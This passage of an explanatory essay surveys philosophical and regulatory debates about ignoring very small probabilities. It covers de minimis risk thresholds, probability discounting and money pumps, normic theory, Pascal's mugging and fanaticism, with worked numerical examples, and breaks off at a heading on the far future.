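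One way to choose a cut-off is to ask the public. In a 2023 survey, Adam Finkel and Branden Johnson asked people what probability of a rapid, painful death from a consumer product they would consider "effectively zero". Shrader-Frechette (2024) reports in *Finkel, Johnson, and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* that the answers supported one in a million. But 30 per cent of respondents could not answer any of four elementary questions about probability. People also choose which products to buy, and they might give a much lower figure for a waste incinerator that somebody else builds next door. Shrader-Frechette doubts that any single level suits every situation.

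Peterson's own solution was to make the limit vague. No exact height makes a person tall, but some people are clearly tall and others clearly aren't. In the same way, he thought, people can disagree about a risk of one in a million while agreeing that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible.

Peterson's vague limit deals with the complaint about 1.00001, but Lundgren and Stefánsson think it doesn't account for how many people bear the risk. If 100 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the expected number of deaths is 0.01. In an imaginary world of 100 billion billion people, a one-in-a-trillion risk to each would kill about 100 million. They therefore revise Peterson's definition so that the vague limit depends on the context. They then argue that nobody can choose the right context.

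### Eight deaths or none

Suppose a chemical gives each of 8 million people a one-in-a-million chance of death. The expected number of deaths is eight. If the chances are independent, the probability that nobody dies is

(1 − 0.000001)⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

so there is a 99.97 per cent chance of at least one death. Now divide the country into 8,000 districts of 1,000 people. In each district the chance that anyone dies is only about 1 in 1,000, and a local council might reasonably call it de minimis. If every council does so, the whole country ignores a near-certain death.

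Lundgren and Stefánsson think this defeats the purpose of the rule, which is to let people ignore risks that will almost certainly make no difference. If officials can choose whether to judge by district or by country, they can also get contradictory answers about the same chemical.

Judging the risk for everyone at once, the obvious remedy, would require a regulator to know which other chemicals later regulators will approve, because those approvals affect the total risk to people exposed in future. No regulator knows this, and one who did would have little need for a de minimis cut-off. Mumpower had already urged in 1986 that officials judge such rules by their effect on the whole portfolio of risks.

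A rule can be useful without meeting this requirement. An official can avoid the mistake in the example by multiplying the risk to each person by the number of people exposed, which takes only a headcount. US agencies did something like this in the 1980s, acting on smaller individual risks when the expected number of cancers was higher. But a headcount does not show what other risks the same people face.

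### Small chances that add up

In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) included ignoring very small chances among five "mistakes in moral mathematics". One of his examples is voting. On one estimate, a voter in a large, closely contested state had about a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. There were then 200 million Americans. If the better candidate's victory would be worth an average of $15 to each of them, the expected benefit of the vote is

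200,000,000 × $15 ÷ 100,000,000 = $30

which justifies the trip to the polling station if it costs the voter less than $30 in time and trouble.

Parfit held that a nuclear engineer should think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, because the large number of deaths roughly cancels out the small probability. He allowed that it may be irrational to think about the same chance of killing one person. A small chance also matters when it is taken many times. Suppose there are 100 reactors, each with 1,000 components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. In ten days the operators take that chance a million times, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent.

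The engineer's case would exceed a threshold on expected harm, like Fiksel's, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people is one expected death. But such a threshold does not protect a person who faces many small risks from different sources. If someone bears 1,000 separate risks of death, each of one in a million a year, the total is almost exactly 1 in 1,000 a year. That is ten times the most that HSE would normally let an industry impose on a member of the public, yet a regulator who checked each source separately would object to none of them.

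Shrader-Frechette thinks this is close to most people's real situation. By one estimate, the typical American's body contains about 1,800 toxic chemicals. If each carried a lifetime risk of one in a million, the total risk would be about 1 in 560. Shrader-Frechette accepts that a chemical's presence doesn't prove harm, but four common carcinogens alone are estimated to give 83 million Americans a cancer risk above 1 in 1,000.

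Regulators can allow for this by setting a stricter limit where they expect many sources. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, this is why the FDA's limits for food additives were lower than the thresholds proposed for radiation, which has far fewer sources. If an agency wants to keep a person's total risk below 1 in 10,000 and expects 1,000 sources, it can allow each source a risk of 1 in 10 million. The British regulators did much the same when they assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, which was also a guess.

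Small costs also add up. Finkel and Johnson describe a policy that would charge 100 million people $1 each to spare 1,000 people a 1 in 100 risk of death. It would save about ten lives at $10 million each. They object that a conventional cost-benefit analysis would reject the policy even though nobody would miss the dollar. But a thousand such policies would cost each person $1,000.

### The playground paint

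Lundgren and Stefánsson have a separate objection to rules that ignore a small risk completely. In their example, a committee has to choose between two playground paints that are identical except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the risk is below the threshold, the rule treats the paints as equally good. Yet the safer paint is never worse, and it is better if a child with the condition comes to play.

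Anyone who builds a formal decision theory that ignores small probabilities has to deal with this problem, but it matters much less for a rule of thumb. People who ignore small risks to save time have no reason to ignore one that somebody has already found and that takes no effort or money to avoid.

### A shortcut for people with limited time

Adler looked for a moral theory that would give even a perfect reasoner a reason to use a threshold. Theories of rights seemed the most promising, since perhaps one person wrongs another only by imposing a risk above some level. But suppose someone, for fun, exposes a stranger to a bomb with a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding, and it explodes. Philosophers who have written about such cases tend to think that this wrongs the stranger. Driving to work may carry a greater risk of killing a pedestrian, but people accept it because driving is useful.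 A threshold based only on the size of the risk ignores this difference. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, likewise argued against considering a technology's risks apart from its benefits or the views of the people exposed.

In Adler's view, only the limits of real decision makers could justify a threshold. Suppose an agency has 1,000 chemicals to assess. A full study of one chemical costs $1 million and a quick check costs $10,000. If the check puts 900 chemicals below the threshold, the agency fully studies only the other 100 and spends $110 million instead of $1 billion. But the agency saves nothing if it needs the full study to learn whether a chemical is below the threshold, as the FDA did with its two dyes.

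Saving money doesn't by itself justify a cut-off, because the agency could save even more by deciding with a coin toss. A threshold of 1 in 10 would be cheap to apply but far too high. Even a low threshold can leave out much more risk than it appears to if it excludes many outcomes. An analyst who drops 500 possible accidents, each with a chance of one in a million a year, leaves out a total risk of 1 in 2,000 a year.

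Adler found no accepted method for telling good shortcuts from bad ones. To work out whether a shortcut is worth its errors, an official would have to compare it with the full analysis, and that comparison costs more than the full analysis alone. This is a serious problem for a single decision, but an agency that will apply a rule hundreds of times could check a sample. For $30 million, it could properly study 30 of the 900 exempted chemicals, picked at random, and learn roughly how often the threshold lets through a harm that would be cheap to prevent.

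### When the evidence is strong

In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) replied to Lundgren and Stefánsson that the debate had relied too much on probabilities. They defended the principle by also considering the knowledge behind a probability estimate, so that we may set aside a small risk when that knowledge is strong.

Records of thousands of workers over several decades are a better reason to ignore a chemical than one study of rats, even if both give the same estimate of the risk. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, gives the example of experts who put the chance that a new medical microbe will become virulent at 1 in 100 million. For the people who have to decide, the main question may be how certain the experts can be of that figure.

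Strong evidence about a risk doesn't change the number of people exposed to it. If scientists knew for certain that a chemical carried a one-in-a-million risk of death, it would still be expected to kill eight people out of 8 million. Lundgren and Stefánsson made this point in 2020, arguing that the problems they identified with the de minimis principle arise at every level of uncertainty. In their rejoinder, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), they clarified their argument that the principle faces problems whether officials apply it locally or globally.

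### A line drawn for convenience

Nobody could act without setting some possibilities aside, and Hansson suggests ways to choose them that don't require a probability. In one of Hansson's examples, a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark might somehow lead to a nuclear war, but not building it might do so just as easily, so the possibility gives no reason either way. Releasing a new species of earthworm is different, because it brings far more uncertainty than leaving the existing worms alone. Hansson would take an unknown danger more seriously if it comes from something new, particularly if the effects could spread widely or upset an ecosystem.

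Where officials do have a probability, a fixed threshold lets companies know in advance what they must achieve. Its exact position can be a convention, like a voting age of 18. In the country of 8 million, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.00001 in a million would allow 0.00008 more expected deaths, so Peterson's complaint about exact numbers has little force against a rule of thumb. Raising it to 1 in 10,000 would allow about 800 expected deaths instead of eight, and a government would need a better reason than convention to do that.

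Adler doubts that such lines are as easy to enforce as they look, because experts can dispute the estimate that a company compares with the threshold. An agency can limit these disputes by also fixing the method of calculation, as the FDA did for drug residues. But the method is partly a convention too, and it can matter more than the threshold. In the earlier example, the FDA's switch from a curve to a straight line more than cancelled out a hundredfold loosening of the limit.

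## Can a rational person ignore small probabilities?

Adler defended thresholds only as a shortcut for people with limited time and reasoning power. Some philosophers go further and think that even a perfect reasoner may, or must, ignore a very small probability. The idea is about 300 years old and began with a puzzle about gambling.

In the *St Petersburg game*, the player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n flips, the prize is $2ⁿ, so heads on the first flip pays $2, on the second $4 and on the third $8. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1 in 2ⁿ, and every possible length of game therefore adds $1 to the expected winnings:

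(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The game's expected winnings are infinite, so someone who maximises expected winnings should pay any price to play, although half of all games pay only $2. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, traces the puzzle to the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed a version of it in 1713. Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins. He proposed that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however large the prize.

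His cousin Daniel Bernoulli published a different answer in 1738. An extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, so the game's expected utility can be finite even though its expected winnings are not. This works for money, but the prize could instead be something like extra days of life, which may not lose value in this way.

The French naturalist Buffon set a threshold for Nicolaus's idea. He estimated that a 56-year-old man had a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in the next 24 hours, a risk that reasonable people ignore. He treated anything less likely as having no chance of happening. Under that rule, only the first 13 flips count, and the St Petersburg game is worth about $13. Condorcet, a French mathematician, used 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily chances of death at 47 and at 37. That threshold makes the game worth about $17.

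Buffon's figure is for a single day, and over a year it adds up to about 1 in 28.

### Two modern defenders

Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019, arguing that people ought to treat very small probabilities as zero because otherwise they can end up giving away everything they have for gambles they will almost certainly lose. He sets his own threshold at roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion, based on the chance of a fair coin landing tails about 50 times in a row, but thinks other people may choose a different threshold.

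Nicholas Smith had made the weaker claim in 2014 that ignoring small probabilities is permissible but not required. He reasoned that making decisions is a practical activity, and that practical activities never require infinite precision. He was trying to solve the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game in which wins alternate with losses. The expected value of the Pasadena game depends on the order in which the possible results are added. If the player ignores very long games, only a finite number of results remain, and their total is the same in any order. That same year, Alan Hájek, who had devised the game with Harris Nover, criticised the idea of ignoring small probabilities.

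Neither defence gives much support to regulators. Monton's threshold is about 2 billion times lower than one in a million. Smith allows the threshold to vary from one decision to another. If a decision has only finitely many outcomes, the threshold can be lower than the probability of every outcome, and then the rule changes nothing.

### Dropping outcomes one at a time

Monton admitted that he did not have a complete decision theory to offer. Kosonen tried to work out what one would look like, starting with the simplest version, *naive discounting*. The decision maker chooses a threshold t, drops every outcome with a probability below t, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

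value of A = Σ Pr(O | A) × u(O) ÷ Σ Pr(O | A)

Both sums cover only the outcomes with a probability of at least t.

The result depends on how the decision maker lists the outcomes. Suppose a raffle has 100,000 tickets, 20 of which win identical cars worth $20,000 each, and the threshold t is 1 in 10,000. The chance of winning a car is 2 in 10,000, so it counts, and a ticket is worth about $4. But if the buyer lists each winning number as a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 100,000, so the buyer drops all 20 and the ticket is worth nothing. If the buyer lists the losing numbers separately too, no outcomes are left, and the formula divides zero by zero.

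One remedy is to count equally good outcomes as a single outcome. This works if the cars are identical, but if each had a slightly different value, the buyer would again ignore them all.

Naive discounting also treats two options as equal when one is never worse than the other and might be better, the fault that Lundgren and Stefánsson illustrated with playground paint. Kosonen shows that using ordinary expected utility to break ties isn't enough to fix this. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100. A plain ticket pays $10 for numbers 1 to 50, $100 for number 51 and nothing for the rest. An improved ticket is the same, except that number 50 pays $100 instead of $10.

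With a threshold of 3 per cent, the buyer ignores the $100 prize on both tickets. The plain ticket is then worth 0.50 ÷ 0.99 × $10, or $5.05, and the improved one 0.49 ÷ 0.98 × $10, or $5.00. These values differ, so no tie-breaker applies, and the rule favours the plain ticket even though the improved one pays at least as much whatever number comes up.

### Dropping states of the world

The buyer could instead ignore improbable *states*, such as "the machine picks number 50". The buyer would then ignore numbers 50 and 51 for both tickets, which makes the tickets equal, and would correctly choose the improved ticket using the tie-breaker.

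This rule, *state discounting*, can lead to circular preferences. Kosonen's example uses three gambles on a number from 1 to 100, with a threshold of 2 per cent.

| Gamble | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot | $1,000 | $1,000 | nothing |
| Steady | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Mixed | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the gambler compares Jackpot with Steady, numbers 1 and 2 have the same results, so they form one state with a probability of 2 per cent. The gambler counts that state, and Jackpot wins by $20 to $10. When the gambler compares Steady with Mixed, number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1 per cent. The gambler ignores it, and Steady wins by $10 to $1. When the gambler compares Mixed with Jackpot, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states. The gambler ignores both, and Mixed wins by $1 to nothing. The gambler therefore prefers Jackpot to Steady, Steady to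 Mixed, and Mixed to Jackpot.

Comparing all three options at once avoids the circle, because the gambler ignores numbers 1 and 2 throughout and chooses Steady. But if someone then withdraws Mixed, which the gambler had not chosen, the gambler switches to Jackpot.

Anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which ones to ignore. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that every such procedure either produces circular preferences or still lets tiny chances of enormous prizes dominate decisions.

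### Cutting off the tails

Kosonen finds *tail discounting* more plausible. The decision maker orders the outcomes from worst to best, removes a total probability of t from each end, and scales up the remaining probabilities. The table shows the result for the two tickets, with t again at 3 per cent.

| Result | Plain ticket | Plain, trimmed | Improved ticket | Improved, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
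| Nothing | 49% | 46% | 49% | 46% |
| $10 | 50% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| $100 | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Expected winnings | $6.00 | $5.11 | $6.90 | $5.11 |

The trimmed probabilities add up to 94 per cent, so each ticket is worth 0.48 ÷ 0.94 × $10, or $5.11. The improved ticket is worth more on the untrimmed figures, which breaks the tie in its favour.

Tail discounting also handles the raffle, because it adds up probability from the end of the ranked outcomes instead of judging each outcome separately. If the threshold t is 1 in 10,000, the buyer ignores half the chance of winning a car and values the ticket at about $2, no matter how many separate outcomes the cars are divided into.

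For dangers to life, though, the rule may ignore much less than its supporters want. Suppose someone already has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying this year, and t is 1 in 10,000. Trimming removes only a tenth of that chance. If a chemical adds a risk of one in a million, the added risk counts in full, because the existing chance of death already exceeds the amount the rule removes. To ignore the chemical, the person would have to trim changes from the status quo instead of final outcomes, which is another version that Kosonen describes.

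### Paying to give up an escape

Ignoring small probabilities also causes problems when people make several choices in a row. In 2016 Yoaav Isaacs argued that someone who does this can end up taking very large risks for very little reward. For example, a person with Buffon's threshold would accept a 1 in 20,000 chance of death for $1. Over 50,000 such choices, the person would earn at most $50,000 and have a 92 per cent chance of dying. Nicholas Smith and Monton replied that people should evaluate similar choices together, as a single decision. That answers this example, but it doesn't help when the choices are different.

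Expected utility theory follows from four axioms about rational preference, so a theory that departs from it must violate at least one of them. Kosonen's *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024) shows that discounting small probabilities violates two, Continuity and Independence.

*Continuity* requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer a gamble between A and C to B, if the chance of A is high enough. Suppose a naive discounter with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, who values money in proportion to its amount, has a ticket with exactly that chance of winning $10 million. The ticket is worth $1,000, so the discounter prefers it to a sure $100. But any reduction in the chance of winning, even to 1 in 10,001, makes the ticket worthless. So someone who ignores tiny probabilities would pay hundreds of dollars to raise the chance of winning by about 1 in 100 million. A vague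 threshold might soften this problem. Kosonen considers the problem less serious than the next one because the buyer at least gets a slightly better chance for the money.

*Independence* requires that if someone prefers one option to another, they should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same chance of some third option. Tail discounting violates this requirement. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and a player can choose a safe draw or a risky one. In either draw, 98 of the balls pay $1. The other two pay nothing in the safe draw, but in the risky draw they lead to a coin toss, and the player either wins $1 or loses $1 million.

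Nearly everyone would rather have nothing than face that coin toss, and a tail discounter with a threshold of 1 per cent agrees. By Independence, the discounter should therefore prefer the safe draw. But the chance of losing $1 million in the risky draw is only 1 per cent, so the discounter trims it and values the draw at $1.00. After trimming, the safe draw still has a 1 per cent chance of paying nothing, and its value is 0.97 ÷ 0.98, or about $0.99. So the discounter prefers the risky draw, and would even if the possible loss were $1 billion.

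A trader can exploit this preference with a *money pump*, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have had for free. The discounter starts with the risky draw, and the trader explains both offers in advance:

1. Before the draw, the discounter may pay half a cent to keep the risky draw and receive no further offers.
2. If the discounter refuses and one of the two bad balls comes up, the trader will offer to cancel the coin toss at no charge.

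The discounter reasons backwards from the second offer. If a bad ball came up, the chance of losing $1 million would be 50 per cent, far above the threshold, so the discounter would accept that offer. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to the safe draw, which the discounter values at $0.99. Accepting it leads to the risky draw minus half a cent, which the discounter values at $0.995. So the discounter in effect pays half a cent to give up an escape from the coin toss, although refusing both offers would have left the same risky draw for free.

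A plant owner who thought this way about a very rare flood would pay a little to avoid having an evacuation plan.

### Ways to resist the money pump

The discounter could consider each offer without thinking ahead. This would stop this trader's scheme from working, because the discounter would refuse the first offer and accept the second. But another trader could start the discounter with the safe draw, sell the risky one for half a cent, and then offer to cancel the coin toss if a bad ball came up. The discounter would accept both offers and end up back with the safe draw, half a cent poorer.

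A more promising policy is *resolute choice*, making a plan and sticking to it. A resolute discounter plans to refuse both offers and pays nothing. But if a bad ball comes up, the discounter has to go through with a coin toss for $1 million even though the trader is offering to cancel it. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory would recommend that. She also concludes that it does not work to avoid any choice that could lead to a result the person would reject if all the options were available at once.

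A discounter might reply that few people ever meet such a trader. Kosonen answers that the preference is bad even without one, because the discounter would also commit to the coin toss in advance if they could. She concedes that a defender could call this begging the question, since anyone who thinks it rational to prefer the risky draw will also think it rational to commit to it. Money pumps can also exploit expected utility maximisers whose utilities have no upper limit, though this takes infinitely many possible outcomes.

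Someone who ignores small probabilities seems to confuse "too unlikely to plan for" with "will not happen". Drawing a ball from an urn can raise a probability from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and a sensible person would want to be able to react. A rule of thumb for ignoring small probabilities allows this, because people can drop the rule when circumstances change. Ignoring them is much harder to defend as part of a theory of perfect rationality.

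### Ignoring what would need a special explanation

Martin Smith, who gave the example of driving to the shops for a missing ingredient, proposes ignoring *abnormal* risks, whatever their probability. A risk is abnormal if its occurrence would need a special explanation. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes takes an hour, there must be a reason, such as a breakdown or roadworks. If a poker opponent's hand beats three of a kind, that may be just as unlikely, but it needs no explanation beyond bad luck.

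He supports this by comparing two ways of getting painkillers for a friend with a headache. Many people would drive to a pharmacy, although they might kill someone on the way. They would not get the painkillers by putting one bullet in one of a huge number of revolvers, picking a revolver at random and firing it at an innocent person. With enough revolvers, the second method is less likely to kill anyone, so any probability threshold that lets people ignore the risk of driving also lets them ignore the risk of firing. But a death on the road would require something to go wrong, such as brake failure, whereas the loaded chamber could come up just as easily as any other.

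Smith's *normic* theory gives each outcome an abnormality rank: 0 if it is perfectly normal, and a higher whole number the more explanation it would need. The decision maker may drop outcomes whose rank is above some threshold, then weigh the others by their ordinary probabilities. The key rule is that "X or Y" is only as abnormal as the more normal of the two:

ab(X or Y) = min{ab(X), ab(Y)}

The theory avoids the problem with the raffle by using ranks instead of a probability threshold. In Smith's example, a homeowner wants to drill into a wall that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing blue asbestos and the same chance of containing brown. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, the homeowner could ignore each type separately but not asbestos in general, because the combined chance exceeds the threshold. With ranks, if asbestos in general is normal enough to count, at least one of the two types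 must also count.

The same rule applies to the revolvers. One of the chambers must come up, so "some chamber comes up" has rank 0. If all the chambers are equally normal, each must also have rank 0, so nobody may ignore the chamber with the bullet, however many revolvers there are.

Aircraft certifiers already do something similar when they rely on judgement, and not on probabilities, to leave out the most implausible single failures.

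But the rule that solves these problems creates another, which Smith leaves open. Suppose 20 props hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any one fails. Engineers have tested every prop, so each failure would be abnormal. A collapse is then no more normal than a single failure, so the theory could let someone thinking of moving in ignore the risk of collapse. Yet if each prop independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance of collapse is about 18 per cent.

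### Lundgren and Stefánsson's objections

In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) object that the theory has the same trouble with the playground paint if the child's condition is abnormal as well as rare. Smith offers two replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. He could accept the result, since a person who may ignore the condition may also treat the paints as equal. Or he could use ordinary expected utility to break ties, which would always rule out the worse paint.

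They also object that abnormal risks can be worth preventing. Addison's disease and an underactive thyroid are abnormal conditions that can kill but have cheap treatments. A risk can also be abnormal without being rare, in which case the theory might let someone ignore a high probability of death. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. A traveller with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore the possibility of early Lyme disease when booking a holiday. The disease would need less explanation if the traveller found a bite, and its absence would become harder to explain if a fever or rash developed.

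Their last objection is that the worst dangers are often the most abnormal. For example, extremely high radon levels in building materials are more abnormal than ordinary levels and do more harm. Smith replies that if a builder knows only that levels are usually low, a high level in one batch needs no special explanation. It would need one if the batch had passed a thorough test. He accepts that the theory lets people ignore some extreme outcomes, and thinks it should. The road to one shop may pass closer to some embassies than the road to another, which very slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car and so indirectly starting a nuclear war. Smith thinks people can ignore that difference when choosing where to shop.

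The reply about radon works, but it makes the theory less useful to regulators, who rarely have anything but statistical evidence about cancer risks. If statistics showing that high radon levels are rare don't make those levels abnormal, then a statistical estimate that a chemical causes cancer in one person in a million may not make the cancer abnormal either.

In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Smith (2025) develops the theory for people who think that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a life. If such people gave a death infinite disutility, any chance of killing someone would be infinitely bad, so they could never risk driving to the pharmacy. They also couldn't choose between a medicine with a 20 per cent chance of killing the patient and one with a 1 in 100 million chance. Smith instead measures lives and headaches on separate scales, and uses abnormality to decide which risks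 of death a person may ignore. Avoiding these problems may be the strongest reason for wanting a de minimis rule in a theory of rational choice, but it matters only to people who give lives this kind of priority.

Smith's theory also only *permits* people to ignore abnormal risks, so when ignoring them and counting them lead to different choices, both choices are rational. That seems reasonable for someone planning a holiday, but a company deciding whether to build a sea wall could choose whichever method made the wall unnecessary, and its neighbours could not call the choice irrational.

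## Does a threshold protect against Pascal's mugging?

Philosophers who want to ignore small probabilities are often thinking of cases in which a tiny chance of an enormous gain seems to outweigh everything else. The best known is Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in a 2007 blog post, and Bostrom (2009) retold it as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*.

An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times the money in it. Pascal refuses. He thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep a promise like that. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the money, Pascal thinks the chance is much lower.

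The mugger then says he has magical powers and can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. He asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days, so Pascal's expected gain is

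1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. Naming a lower probability would not have helped him, because the mugger could have promised more days. If he made a mistake, it was naming a single probability for every possible promise before hearing the mugger's.

### The case for fanaticism

*Fanaticism* is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, that probability of some larger good is better than the sure good. A probability ε of a good worth V has a higher expected value than a sure good worth v whenever V is greater than v ÷ ε. Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value is therefore a fanatic.

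The main argument for fanaticism doesn't assume expected value theory. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. This multiplies the prize by ten and barely reduces the chance of getting it, so it seems foolish to refuse. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 swaps the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting it is

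0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 ÷ 10²²

and the person almost certainly dies that night.

Anyone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the original must either reject some swap or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Rejecting a swap means that, at some point, no increase in the prize could make up for a 0.1 per cent cut in the chance of winning it. The devil can also make the cuts as small as he likes. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* uses a similar argument and concludes that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives.

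In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk reaches a similar conclusion about rescues without relying on a long series of swaps. A captain can take a rescue boat to only one of two islands. The boat is certain to reach the small island, which has one inhabitant, and has a 1 in 3 chance of reaching the large one, which has four. If nobody knows which of the five people is on which island, heading for the small island gives each person a 1 in 5 chance of being saved, while heading for the large one gives each a chance of 4/5 × 1/3, or about 27 per cent. The large island is therefore the better choice for everyone. If all lives count equally, it should still be the better choice once the captain learns who is where. The same reasoning applies if the chance of reaching the large island is one in a trillion, provided that more than a trillion times as many people live there.

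Even someone who ignores small probabilities would presumably want the higher chance of survival, which makes this argument hard for them to resist.

### The case against it

The simplest objection to fanaticism is that it seems absurd. Hardly anyone would give up a long and happy life for a gamble that offers a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better life and instant death otherwise. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in a million.

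Beckstead and Thomas raise a more serious problem. For a fanatic, a version of the St Petersburg game can be better than every prize it could award. Whatever prize the fanatic wins, they would rather exchange it for a ticket to an identical game, even though the two tickets were equally good before the first game. So the fanatic knows before playing that every possible result will be a disappointment, which is strange.

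Fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good, given a few weak assumptions. Bostrom's mugger says his powers are finite, but he could persuade a fanatic by promising eternal bliss.

### What the threshold stops

A threshold stops Bostrom's mugger. Pascal would keep his wallet if he ignored chances below one in a million, or below Buffon's 1 in 10,000. Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion would also work, but only barely. Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the man has magical powers, which is above Monton's threshold. If he had given the same chance to the man both having the powers and using them as promised, he would have had to pay.

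The mugger could get past a threshold by telling a more believable story. Beckstead and Thomas consider a tail discounter, who ignores the very best and worst outcomes, with a threshold of 1 in 100,000. If value has no upper limit, this person will still give up any sure good for a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of something good enough. Beckstead and Thomas see no way to set the threshold so that it excludes all the objectionable gambles and no others.

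Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, gives an example of a gamble that a threshold should not exclude. A warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. He asks for some pocket change and promises in return to hand over the medicine if Los Angeles has snow at daybreak a week later. Kaczmarek would pay the warlord but not the mugger, even if the two gambles had the same expected value. No threshold on probability can separate them if they are equally unlikely. Kaczmarek would instead ignore only outlandish possibilities, which could come true only if the world worked in a way the person scarcely believes it does. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely but requires no magic. Kaczmarek still leaves people free to take the outlandish gamble if they want to. The proposal resembles Martin Smith's idea of ignoring abnormal risks.

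### Small probabilities and small changes

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) argues that the debate has focused on the wrong cases. People rarely choose between a sure good and a tiny chance of a huge one. More often, the huge good already has a substantial probability, and they can raise that probability very slightly. The table fills in the paper's two examples with numbers, which could stand for lives saved.

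| Choice | Option | Possible results | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny probability | Safe | 1 for certain | 1 |
| Tiny probability | Gamble | 2 in a million chance of 1,000,000, otherwise 0 | 2 |
| Small change | Safe | 49.9999% chance of 1,000,001, otherwise 1 | 500,000 |
| Small change | Gamble | 50.0001% chance of 1,000,000, otherwise 0 | 500,001 |

In both choices, gambling means giving up a sure gain of 1 to raise the chance of winning a million by 2 in a million. Tarsney thinks anyone who finds it fanatical to gamble in one case will find it fanatical in the other. But a threshold of 1 in 100,000 excludes the prize only when its total probability is below that level. When the prize already has a chance of about one half, a tail discounter would still gamble, because there is no small probability to ignore.

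Voting is like this, because a candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning anyway and one more vote raises it slightly. Work to prevent human extinction is similar, since extinction isn't certain without one person's help and is still possible with it. Someone could still describe a vote as having a tiny chance of making a big difference, and ignore it for that reason. Tarsney replies that people should care how things turn out, not how much of the result is due to them.

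### A thousand swaps

A consistent opponent of fanaticism would therefore have to reject it in both kinds of case. There would be some sure improvement that they always preferred to shifting some small, fixed probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however far apart the two outcomes were. Tarsney proves that this conflicts with three modest principles: preferences should not be circular, a guaranteed better outcome should be preferred to a guaranteed worse one, and any outcome could be made at least slightly better or worse.

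Suppose someone thinks that one extra year of happy life for certain always matters more than a 1 in 1,000 change in the probability of anything else. A machine will pick a number from 1 to 1,000, and the person starts with 1,001 years of life whatever it picks. A trader offers to add a year in every case but take away 1,001 years if the number is 1. The person accepts, and the trader then offers the same deal for number 2, and so on.

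| Years of life if the machine picks | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 | Number 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 | 1,001 |
| After 1 swap | 1 | 1,002 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| After 2 swaps | 2 | 2 | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| After 1,000 swaps | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The person prefers the result of every swap to what they had before, but ends up with 1,000 years for certain instead of 1,001. Each swap adds one year and takes away 1.001 years on average, a loss too small for this person to care about until it has happened a thousand times. If they ignored only changes below 1 in 10¹⁵, completing the circle would take about 10¹⁵ swaps. Tarsney admits that this makes the problem less pressing, but still thinks circular preferences are a very serious drawback.

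Tail discounting satisfies all three principles, so it can't rule out fanaticism about small changes. If the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent, a tail discounter will sacrifice as much as someone who maximises expected value to reduce it by one in a trillion. A different rule, which Tarsney calls quantile discounting, avoids this kind of fanaticism. It compares two options at each point from their worst outcomes to their best, and chooses the one that is better almost everywhere. But it would accept every one of the trader's swaps.

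### The far future

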